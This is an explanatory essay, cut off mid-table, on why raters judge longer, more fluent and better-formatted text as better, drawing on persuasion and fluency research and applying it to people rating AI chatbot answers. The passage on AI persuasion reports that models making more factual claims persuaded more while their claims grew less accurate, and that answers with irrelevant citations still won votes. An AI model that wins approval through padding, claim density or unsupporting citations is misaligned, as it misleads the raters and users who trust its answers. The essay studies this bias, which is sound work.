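# Why Fluent, Long and Well-Formatted Text Is Judged Better: Processing Fluency, Effort Heuristics and the Rating of AI Answers

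## Judging text that one cannot fully check

People often have to judge writing whose claims they cannot check. Patients do this with medical leaflets, managers do it with consultants' reports, and many people now do it with answers from AI chatbots, reading two at a time and picking the better one. Psychologists have long studied how features other than a text's substance sway such judgments, including its length, the number of points it makes, how easily it reads and how much work seems to have gone into it.

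Suppose an annotator, a person who rates or compares AI answers, often to supply training or evaluation data, has about five minutes for a question on how a country she has never lived in taxes a pension when its owner moves abroad. One answer is four plain sentences long. The other fills a screen and a half, with headings and eight numbered points, and the two disagree on whether any tax is due. To find out which is right, she would have to find the statute and work out which exceptions apply, and she doesn't have time for that. Careful reading helps only a little, because it can expose a contradiction inside an answer but not a false statement about a rule she doesn't know.

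She can see at once that one answer is longer and tidier and seems to have taken more work. Each of these features can serve as a cue, a feature of a text that a reader uses as evidence of its quality. If the cues carry any information about quality, using them sensibly will give better judgments than tossing a coin.

Her choice is a preference vote, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers collect these votes from annotators, train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Public ranking sites collect votes from ordinary users, who type a question, see two answers without the chatbots' names and pick one. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each chatbot. Averaging over thousands of votes removes errors that differ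 from rater to rater, but not the bias from a cue that pushes most raters the same way.

### Cue validity and cue use

The usual framework for such judgments is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in his research on visual perception. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, one side of the lens holds the criterion, which the judge wants to know but cannot observe (here, the quality of the answer), and the other side holds the judgment. The cues between them are observable, but each is only a fallible indicator of the criterion.

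Cue validity and cue use are separate correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the two quantities have no straight-line relation, and at 1 they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the criterion, such as how strongly length goes with actual quality in the texts that people are judging. Cue use, which specialists call "cue utilization", is the correlation between the cue and the judgment, such as how strongly length goes with the ratings that people give. Accuracy, which Brunswik's followers call achievement, is the correlation between judgment and criterion.

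The standard worked example is Kenneth Hammond's 1955 study of clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on an ordinary IQ test. Median achievement, the correlation between estimates and scores, was 0.47. Because he had the test scores, Hammond could also work out how well each inkblot feature tracked IQ and how heavily each clinician relied on it. Doing the same for AI answers requires a measure of quality that, like the IQ test, does not come from raters who respond to the same cues. Such a measure is easy enough to find for questions with a known correct answer but much harder to find for advice or explanation.

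An equation from the 1960s splits achievement into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts true quality, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the judge's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums, so it is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the best sum does. $C$ captures any agreement between judgment and quality that the listed cues do not explain. If the list contains only surface features, knowledge of pension law would show up in $C$. For the annotator, $C$ is close to zero, which leaves $r_a = G R_e R_s$. Since neither $G$ nor $R_s$ can exceed 1, her accuracy cannot exceed $R_e$, however well she weights the surface features.

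Cues also correlate with one another, which makes the correlation between any single cue and ratings hard to interpret. Long answers tend to contain more points and more headings, so length would correlate with ratings even if raters responded only to the number of points. Interpretation is harder still when cues work in combination. For example, headings may help a long answer but look silly on a short one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the importance of an individual cue may then be difficult or impossible to assess.

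Asking raters what swayed them is only a partial remedy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, draws on a method called policy capturing, in which researchers estimate the weight of each cue from a person's repeated judgments and compare it with the weight that the person reports. Earlier policy-capturing studies found that people have real but incomplete insight into how they judge. A mismatch between the two weights may mean that the judge lacks insight or judges inconsistently, or that the researcher measured the wrong features.

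### When the use of a cue is a bias

If longer answers are better on average, a rater who cannot check two answers should lean somewhat towards the longer one. The rater is biased when a feature such as length affects their judgment more than its actual connection with quality warrants.

A correlation between length and ratings does not by itself prove bias. Suppose that length correlates with quality at 0.4 in some set of answers, and that an expert rates every answer at exactly its true quality. Her ratings will also correlate with length at 0.4, even if she never considers length. Now suppose that another rater sees only the length of each answer and makes the best guess he can from it. His ratings correlate with length at 1 and with quality at only 0.4, but he is not overrating long answers given the only information he has. Cue use (the correlation between length and ratings) can therefore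 exceed cue validity (the correlation between length and quality) without any bias.

Slopes give a cleaner comparison. Put ratings and true quality on the same 100-point scale, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that quality rises by 2 points on average for every extra 100 words. Ratings that also rise by 2 points per 100 words give length the credit it warrants. This holds for the expert and for the man who sees only length. If ratings rise by 5 points instead, the bias is the difference:

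$$\text{bias} = b_{\text{rating}} - b_{\text{quality}} = 5 - 2 = 3 \text{ points per 100 words}$$

A negative difference would mean that raters give long answers too little credit.

How much people should rely on a cue such as length depends on which texts they are judging. Length may predict quality well in one collection and not at all in another. Brunswik wanted psychologists to study judgment in natural environments partly for reasons like this. Kaufmann and colleagues regret that many later researchers cite him but do not design their tasks accordingly.

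The same issue affects how one should read experiments. A researcher can add padding, text with no new relevant information, to half of the answers and see whether ratings rise. This isolates the causal effect of length far better than a collection of votes can. But the added length is no sign of quality, so a rater who uses length to judge quality will go wrong here, even if that rule works tolerably well elsewhere. Whether the rule is a bias outside the experiment depends on how length and quality are related in the answers she normally reads, and on what else she can see. If she has verified every claim, she has no reason to give credit for length itself.

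The problem is clearest when judges rely heavily on a cue that has almost no validity. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example from language models, not people, that had to judge whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, all of the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although this cue correlated with the truth at only 0.03. They did not use first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33.

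### The elaboration likelihood model

The lens model measures how much people use a cue, but it does not predict when they will use it more. To predict that, psychologists have mostly used two theories of persuasion that took shape around 1980. One is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which holds that persuasion depends on the merits of arguments when people are willing and able to think, and more on cues when they are not. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as careful thought about the information relevant to an issue, including checking the arguments against what the reader already knows.

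Motivation rises when the topic matters to the reader personally or when she feels responsible for the outcome, and it is higher in people who enjoy thinking. Ability depends on prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and whether the text is comprehensible. Scrutiny requires both motivation and ability. A bonus for careful work would make the annotator try harder, but she would still not know enough pension law to check the answer. Petty and Cacioppo write that a reader who wants to evaluate the arguments but cannot may have to fall back on cues.

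They compare her position, in effect, to that of a student who has not learned the material for a multiple-choice exam and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer. Such a student may be thinking hard, but not about the question. Relying on cues is therefore not the same as laziness, and measures that only increase effort may not stop people from relying on them.

The ELM's two "routes" are the ends of a continuum. The central route is attitude change through scrutiny of arguments, and the peripheral route is change through cues without such scrutiny. Partial checking, in any degree, falls between them. For example, the annotator might look up one of the eight numbered points, find it correct and take the other seven on trust. The theory predicts that the less a reader scrutinises the arguments, the more the cues matter relative to them.

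The same feature can also affect judgment differently at different points on the continuum. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. Smokers over fifty, worried about their health, might weigh the reasons if they concern tar content. Teenagers who do not smoke might merely notice that there are a lot of reasons and think a little better of the brand. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, state the implication that adding weak reasons makes a message more persuasive to people who are hardly thinking and less persuasive to people who are thinking hard. Experiments on the number of arguments have tested this implication.

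Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor (the number of reasons) depends on the level of another (the amount of thinking). How much any of this matters depends on effect size, the magnitude of a difference or relationship. Researchers often express it as the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

The ELM also predicts that attitudes formed through cues fade sooner and guide behaviour less well than attitudes formed through scrutiny. This is some reassurance for opinions about a tax policy but very little for preference votes, because a vote enters the data within minutes and stays there even if the rater would no longer agree with it a week later.

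### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently drew a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). In her account, people either process a message systematically, by working through its arguments, or use a heuristic, a simple rule that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. Heuristics take less effort but are less reliable. Someone who relies on them too much will accept some conclusions she would have rejected after scrutiny and reject others she should have accepted.

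*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) gives "argument length equals argument strength" and "experts know best" as examples of such rules. The effort heuristic, the inference that something is better because more work went into it, has the same form. Processing fluency is a feeling rather than a rule. It is the ease a reader feels when perceiving, reading or understanding something, and readers may draw conclusions from it.

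The later version of the theory also explains when people stop evaluating a text. They prefer to spend little effort, but they want a certain degree of confidence in their judgment, the "sufficiency threshold". They use heuristics first, and turn to the arguments only if they are still less confident than they want to be, and then only as far as their ability allows. On this account, an annotator with forty more comparisons to get through may stop reading early if the long answer looks authoritative enough to make her as confident as she wants to be. She should return to the text if higher stakes raise the confidence she wants, or if a warning that length is a poor guide lowers the confidence that length gives her.

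How much the two theories differ is less clear than their proponents have sometimes suggested. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the ELM's routes as mutually exclusive, whereas they say their own modes can operate together. But Petty and Cacioppo make a weaker claim than exclusivity. They describe a continuum with a trade-off, in which cues become relatively less important as scrutiny grows.

A more useful contrast between the heuristic-systematic model and the ELM is how they treat readers who do examine the arguments. In the heuristic-systematic model, if the arguments contradict the cue, scrutiny can override it. If they agree with it, the cue can add its own influence to theirs. If they are ambiguous, the cue can bias how the reader interprets them. The ELM also allows for this bias, but it puts less stress on cues that still add to a judgment when scrutiny is high. The additive case deserves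 the most attention for AI answers, because a long answer is often a reasonably good one too, and even a conscientious rater might then give it credit for its length on top of its quality.

The theories also differ in scope. Peripheral cues in the ELM include emotional associations that involve no rule. The heuristic-systematic model includes motives other than accuracy, such as defending an existing opinion or making a good impression. An annotator who expects a supervisor to compare her choices with those of colleagues might well want to make a good impression.

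Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited these two frameworks with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the ELM's central prediction, but critics still dispute whether the routes are distinct processes and complain that the theory is too flexible to refute. That complaint has some force, because if extra reasons raise a rating, researchers can say afterwards that the reasons served as a cue, and if they lower it, that readers weighed them as arguments. To rule that out, researchers must state beforehand which readers will think hard and what should follow. The strictest way to do this is a preregistered replication, in which researchers repeat an earlier study after publicly recording their hypotheses, sample size and analysis. Psychologists widely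 adopted this practice only in the 2010s, long after the classic persuasion experiments.

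## The number of arguments as a reason to agree

The longer of the two pension answers makes eight numbered points, which the annotator can count without understanding them. If she thinks better of the answer simply because there are eight, she is using the number of arguments as a cue, and eight bad points would impress her as much as eight good ones. To weigh the arguments themselves, she would have to judge whether each point is true and relevant to the tax.

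The number of arguments often deserves some weight, because good independent reasons add up. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and is 1.5 times as likely to meet each supporting argument if the claim is true as if it is false. If the arguments are independent, three bring the odds to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and nine bring them to about 38 to 1. She should be 77% confident after three and 97% confident after nine. But if the nine are three arguments, each put in three ways, the odds stay at 3.4 to 1. Poor arguments can even count against a claim. People who want to convince usually offer their best reasons, so a reader who finds nine bad ones may reasonably suspect that there are no good ones.

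Counting arguments also differs from judging by length, although longer texts usually contain more arguments. A writer can fill 480 words with three arguments of 160 words each or six of 80. A reader who counts arguments will prefer the text with six, while a reader who judges by length will rate the two texts equally.

### The comprehensive-exam experiment

Petty and Cacioppo compared the effects of the number of arguments and their quality in a 1984 experiment, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. Students read a case for introducing a comprehensive exam that they would have to pass to graduate. A Japanese commentary on the study, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (roughly, "Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), describes the procedure. Petty and Cacioppo told some students that the exam would start the following year, which meant it might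 well affect them, and told others that it would start in ten years. The case contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Petty and Cacioppo had chosen the arguments in a pretest, where they also checked that the strong and weak ones were about equally easy to understand. Students then rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

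When the exam was ten years off, students agreed more with nine arguments than with three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. When it was a year off, quality mattered. The number of arguments had no overall effect, because going from three to nine increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak.

A simple formula shows why the pattern is informative. Let $s_i$ be how much argument $i$ helps or hurts the case when a reader thinks about it, $c$ the credit that any argument earns merely by being there, $n$ the number of arguments, and $\lambda$ the share of the judgment that comes from weighing:

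$$\text{agreement} = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + (1-\lambda)\,c\,n$$

In an invented example, a strong argument has $s_i = 2$, a weak one has $s_i = -2$, and $c = 1$. For a reader who hardly thinks, with $\lambda = 0.1$, going from three arguments to nine raises agreement by 6.6 points if the arguments are strong and by 4.2 if they are weak. For a reader who thinks hard, with $\lambda = 0.8$, the same increase raises agreement by 10.8 points with strong arguments and lowers it by 8.4 with weak ones. Adding weak arguments therefore distinguishes the two readers, because agreement rises for one and falls for the other, while adding strong ones reveals little about how someone is judging, because agreement rises for both.

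The result also partly answers the complaint that the ELM can explain anything afterwards, because Petty and Cacioppo fixed the quality of the arguments in advance and decided by experimental assignment which students had a reason to think. However, they call a message strong if people who are told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if the thoughts are mostly unfavourable, as a paper from an argumentation conference points out in *ISSA Proceedings 2002*. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition makes the theory hard to disprove. If strong arguments were no more persuasive than weak ones among people who were thinking hard, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments and would keep the theory.

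His objection weakens half of the 1984 result. Petty and Cacioppo had selected the nine arguments for provoking unfavourable thoughts, so attentive students liked the proposal less after them, as one would expect. But the definition doesn't imply that inattentive students would like it more, and the claim that people treat the number of arguments as a reason to agree depends on that finding.

An earlier experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found a similar pattern with a different cue, the expertise of the source. Attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when the topic was personally relevant, and on the source's expertise when it was not.

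### Longer arguments, but no more of them

The 1984 experiment varied how much reason students had to care. The annotator with the pension question may care a good deal but lacks knowledge. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) came closer to her situation in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They kept the number of arguments at three and varied only the length of each.

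At the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, 120 students spent two minutes listing what they believed about preserving the environment and two more listing relevant things they had done. The total number of items measured how much each student could draw on. One to two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate explained why he was not strongly in favour of preservation. The strong reasons cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. One of the weak reasons was that a third world war would leave nobody to appreciate the environment. Long arguments averaged about 160 words, and short ones averaged 83 in the strong version and 71 in the weak one. The long and short versions gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest had rated them about equally strong.

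Opinions ran from 1, very favourable to preservation, to 15, very unfavourable, so a higher number means that the interview was more persuasive. The average before reading was 2.18. Afterwards, adjusted for where each student had started, the averages were:

| Beliefs and actions listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
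| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among students who could recall little about the topic, the long version shifted opinions about a point and a half more than the short one, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Length made almost no difference to students who could recall the most, and strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn the "length implies strength" heuristic from experience, because compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed.

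The evidence that length affected the groups differently is weaker than it looks in the table. Length had a statistically significant effect only in the group with the least knowledge, but the direct test of whether the effect differed between groups was not significant (*p* < .17). Each average in the table comes from only 8 to 14 students. The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random. In a pretest, students who could list more about the topic also felt more involved in it, with a correlation of 0.51, so motivation may explain part of the pattern.

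Students also rated how strong and convincing the message's arguments were, how carefully the speaker had thought it out and how fairly it treated the evidence. Length had no detectable effect on these ratings in any group. Even the students with the least to draw on rated strong messages well above weak ones, though strong messages did not persuade them more. Length did raise the speaker's apparent expertise, in all groups alike. Judging which answer is better is closer to rating a message than to reporting an opinion on the environment, so the finding about students' opinions does not apply directly to annotators. Length could still sway an annotator who judges an answer by how knowledgeable its author seems.

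### Is counting a different kind of thinking?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argued that persuasion is one process, not two. In their "unimodel", a cue such as an expert's endorsement is evidence, just as an argument is. Someone who reads that a tax will raise revenue may conclude that it is a good tax because they believe that taxes that raise revenue are good. Someone who reads that an economist supports the tax reasons in the same way, from the belief that taxes economists support are good. The number of arguments can also serve as evidence. A reader who believes that policies with nine reasons behind them are usually sound may notice nine reasons for a policy and conclude that it is sound.

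Kruglanski and Thompson also argued that the classic experiments had confounded the type of information with how easy it was to use. Cues were typically brief and came first, whereas arguments were long and came later, so people who were not trying hard used the cues. When Kruglanski and Thompson described a source's qualifications at length, the description swayed involved readers more than uninvolved ones, which reverses the usual pattern for a cue. The 1984 experiment is open to the same criticism, because a student can see at a glance that a page contains nine arguments but needs several minutes to judge whether they are good.

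Petty, Wheeler and Bizer defended the ELM in the same issue of *Psychological Inquiry*, partly by arguing that it had never equated arguments with the text of a message and cues with everything else. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* had already defined an argument as any information that helps someone evaluate a thing on the dimensions that matter to them. Its example is a coffee advertisement showing a couple in a candlelit room. People who cared about their social image offered to pay more for the coffee when the slogan promised a cozy evening, while other people offered more when it described the flavour. Petty and Cacioppo counted both groups as examining the merits. By that standard, a long account of someone's qualifications can be an argument to a reader who studies it. The defence is consistent, but it makes it harder to predict which features of a text will be cues.

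Defenders of the ELM can make a better reply using the effect of the number of arguments. If uninvolved students had weighed the arguments just as involved students did, only less, $\lambda$ in the formula above would be smaller and there would be no second term. Nine weak arguments would then have reduced agreement less than they did among involved students, but they could not have increased it. They did increase it, so the uninvolved students must have responded to something other than the merits of each argument. A unimodel theorist can accept this and say that these students used the number of arguments as evidence, just as they would use any other evidence.

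At that point the two sides disagree mainly about what to call a process. Both expect a reader who cannot check a text to judge it by whatever is easy to see, but they suggest different remedies. If the key factor is how easily a reader can use the information, opening an answer with the one sentence of the statute that settles the pension question might get even a hurried annotator to judge the answer on its substance. Proponents of the ELM usually recommend increasing the annotator's motivation and knowledge.

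### The replication record

Not every study has found that the number of arguments sways uninvolved readers. Before the exam study, Chaiken (1980) gave students either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Six arguments persuaded involved students more than two did, but the number made no difference to uninvolved students, who went by whether they liked the communicator. Chaiken treated the number of arguments as substance and likability as the cue. A 1987 follow-up to the exam study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared three arguments with nine. Students in the high-involvement group were to vote on their own final exam questions. With arguments of moderate quality, neither number nor involvement had a significant overall effect on any measure. This is only mild evidence against the idea that readers are persuaded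 by the number of arguments, because if only the uninvolved half of a sample responds to number, the overall effect is half as large and a small study can easily miss it.

Uninvolved people may use the counting rule only when it comes to mind, and the likability of Chaiken's communicator may have been easier to notice than the difference between two arguments and six. According to a research proposal on the grants database Grantome, earlier work had found that uninvolved people rely more on "length implies strength" when researchers make the rule more accessible to them. Numbered points in a chatbot's answer might likewise bring the counting rule to mind, since they show the total. The rule's effect may also depend on the subject. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, argues that more arguments make a purchase feel less risky when the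 product is practical, but not when people buy it for pleasure. A question about pension tax is closer to the practical case.

The best-known replication dispute about the ELM concerns a neighbouring finding. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) reported that the quality of arguments matters more to people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, a project by Ebersole and colleagues (2016) that repeated ten known effects with about 2,700 students at 20 universities and a further online sample, did not find this interaction. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) attributed this to differences from the original procedure that they thought would blur the effect. They ran both the Many Labs procedure and one closer to the original, and found the interaction only with the one closer to the original.

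Ebersole and colleagues then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The interaction appeared again under the revised procedure but was much smaller, and they could not confirm that this procedure worked better than their own.

None of these replications varied the number of arguments, so they did not test the 1984 result. However, a closely related interaction from the same laboratory and period shrank considerably in a larger sample, so the 1984 effect may also shrink in a larger sample.

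### Claims and citations in AI text

Writing nine reasons used to take longer than writing three, but a chatbot can produce either in seconds. The easiest things for it to add are factual claims and references.

The largest study of claims is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In its experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Models that made more of these claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use other persuasive strategies. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended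 to make their claims less accurate.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues does not show that people were counting arguments. It randomly assigned models and instructions and then measured the density of claims that resulted, so models that made more claims may have differed in other ways too. Participants may also have considered each claim and found it convincing. A reader who believes a false statistic will treat it as an argument, and twenty of them should persuade her more than five even if she never thinks about the total. To detect counting, researchers would have to add claims that readers recognise as weak when they stop to think, as Petty and Cacioppo did with their nine weak arguments. The loss of accuracy matters in either case, because a reader who took a high density of claims as a sign of reliability would often have been wrong.

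Citations allow a sharper test, since one can check whether a cited page supports the sentence it follows. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 preference votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. When the researchers sorted citations by whether the cited page supported the claim, irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes nearly as strongly as supporting ones. An irrelevant citation provides no evidence for its sentence, so any credit users gave it as evidence was undeserved. Some of the association may have another cause, because a chatbot that cites more pages may also write better answers. Randomly adding irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would show how much the citations themselves affect votes.

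Raters seem to be swayed by surface cues even when their job includes judging the sources. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate anonymised chatbots over three rounds. The criteria included whether each cited source existed, was reliable and related to the topic. Evaluators still often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, and superficially plausible citations helped to hide distortions of meaning. As the tasks became denser and answers harder to check, evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed but wrong answers pass.

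This fits the ELM's prediction for people who are trying but unable to evaluate what they read. The design does not isolate the cause, though, because Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds. An evaluator who moves from detailed scales to a checklist might look less closely at the sources even if the answers were no harder to check.

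## Ease of reading and the sense that a text is true or its author able

The evaluators Oliveira and colleagues studied let well-formed but wrong answers pass, perhaps partly because such answers are easy to read. The annotator with the pension question cannot tell whether a sentence about double taxation is correct, but she may trust it a little more because she didn't have to reread any of it.

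Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer defined it as the subjective experience of ease with which people process information. It therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and a paragraph that is fluent for a tax lawyer may be hard to read for her client. Fluency has several sources. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out the words, which depends on things like font and contrast. Linguistic fluency comes from the wording, such as common words and simple sentences, and retrieval fluency is the ease with which something comes to mind. Schwarz et al. (2021) similarly separate the ease of perceiving something from the ease of grasping what it means.

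People who evaluate AI text use the word "fluency" differently. On their rating forms it usually means that the wording is grammatical and natural, which is a property of the text, so a high fluency score does not establish that raters found the text easy to read. A clause from a pension statute can be grammatical and still take three readings to understand, while the fragment "no tax if you move after 65" is easy to follow.

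### How ease becomes a judgment

Easy reading can raise a rating only under certain conditions. The text has to be easy to process, and the reader has to feel that ease, if only vaguely. She has to attribute it to the text rather than to a good night's sleep or a bright screen. She also has to hold some belief about what ease means, such as that true statements sound familiar or that able people write clearly. Which belief she applies depends on the question. She may take ease as a sign that she has met a claim before when asked whether it is true, but as a sign of clear thinking when asked how clever its author is.

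According to Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, people can test a claim by asking whether it fits what they know, is internally consistent, has supporting evidence, comes from a credible source and is accepted by others. They can judge each point by examining the details or by relying on how easy the claim is to process, and ease favours acceptance on all five. People are better at noticing this ease than at identifying its source, so ease that has nothing to do with a claim can still make it seem true.

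Ease of reading may be a somewhat useful cue to truth. Most people have seen Paris named as the capital of France far more often than any other city, so the correct statement should feel more familiar. In five experiments with 712 participants, people judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than false ones. But this helps the annotator very little, because she does not know which claims about pension tax are true.

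For illustration, suppose that 60% of the true statements a reader meets feel easy to read, and 40% of the false ones do. Ease then multiplies the odds that a statement is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 90% of a chatbot's true statements and 90% of its false ones feel easy to read, the factor falls to 1. A reader who still used 1.5 would trust the chatbot's easy-to-read statements a little too much.

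### Print contrast and truth

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether ease of reading affects judgments of truth by varying the colour of statements without changing what they claimed. On a white computer screen, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the moderately visible ones true at about chance level. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

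The colour of a statement's text has no bearing on whether the statement is true, so it gave students no good reason to believe one statement more than another. Its effect on their ratings was small, with an effect size of about 0.13. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54% of the time.

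An effect so small is difficult to reproduce, and the most recent attempt failed. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies, one of them preregistered, with statements in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation did make them easier to process, but contrast did not affect whether people judged the statements true. Perhaps people did not feel the difference, or felt it but did not connect it with truth, and reading times are not enough to tell which. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

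For AI answers, colour contrast matters less than wording, since both answers in a preference vote normally appear in the same font. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) list rhyme and a speaker's accent among the other influences on perceived truth, and argue that word combinations common in everyday language are another. If they are right, chatbots may have an unintended advantage. A language model learns to write by predicting which words tend to follow which, so it should produce many familiar combinations, whether or not its claims are accurate.

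Researchers have also had trouble replicating findings about wording. One experiment found that people were more likely to believe trivia worded concretely than the same trivia worded abstractly. When other researchers repeated it as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data, their results did not fit the original pattern.

### Repetition and truth

The evidence is much stronger for repetition. In the usual experiment, people read a list of trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. Researchers call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, distinguished two measures of it. One compares ratings of the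 same statement at the first and second encounter, and the other compares ratings of repeated and new statements. Across 51 studies, the effect size was about 0.39 on the first measure and about 0.5 on the second.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, reviewed 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time. Only 43 studies had a low risk of bias on the reviewers' criteria, mostly because the others had not registered their plans in advance, but the estimate did not differ reliably between the two groups.

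The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first meet a statement. It was 0.47 when they merely read or heard the statements and 0.42 when they did an irrelevant task, but only 0.10, not clearly above zero, when they judged each statement's truth straight away. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on ease. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false did, and on average they then rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones.

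An annotator who assesses each claim as she reads should therefore be less susceptible than someone who reads a chatbot's answer casually. The protection may not last, since the studies that Ye and colleagues cite found that it faded after about two days, but most votes are cast well before then. Choosing annotators who resist the effect looks less promising, because researchers who measured it twice in the same people found that a person's first score barely predicted their second.

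Long chatbot answers often state a conclusion at the top, explain it and then state it again at the end. If this repetition makes the conclusion seem truer, rewording it may not weaken the effect, because studies that repeated only the gist of a statement found an effect at least as large as studies that repeated it word for word. However, the standard experiments test isolated trivia in lists, where readers have no reason to find repetition tedious. Readers of a chatbot answer may find it tedious if they notice that a paragraph merely repeats an earlier one.

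The figure of 0.37 should not be treated as the effect of fluency in general, because repetition may do more than make a statement easier to process. According to a rival account, the referential theory, repetition also strengthens links in memory between the things the statement mentions, and people judge truth by how well those links fit together. Ye and colleagues treat the two explanations as compatible. If both are right, repetition would still have some effect even if ease had none, which might help explain why repetition has held up so much better than colour contrast.

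### Long words and apparent intelligence

Readers also judge an author's ability by how easy the text is to read. Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) reported five experiments on whether this works.

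He began with personal statements from applicants to graduate school. He made the most complex version by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus, and an intermediate version by replacing every third one. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and how confident they were, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original averaged 0.67, the intermediate version −0.17 and the most complex one −2.1.

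Oppenheimer recognised that swapping words by a mechanical rule may simply produce bad writing, so he had readers rate the author's intelligence using two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one more complex than the other. The complex translation might still have been clumsy as well, so he next took a sociology abstract full of long words and used a thesaurus rule to replace them with shorter ones. If mechanical replacement spoils a text, the simplified abstract should have been rated worse, but readers rated its author as more intelligent. In the last two experiments he kept the wording the same and changed only the print.

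| What differed | People | Judgment | Easier version | Harder version | Two-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words or longest synonyms | 70 | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| Simpler or more complex translation | 39 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 if told it was Descartes, 4.7 if not | 5.6 if told, 4.0 if not | 0.06 |
| Simplified or original abstract | 85 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
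| Plain or ornate font | 51 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
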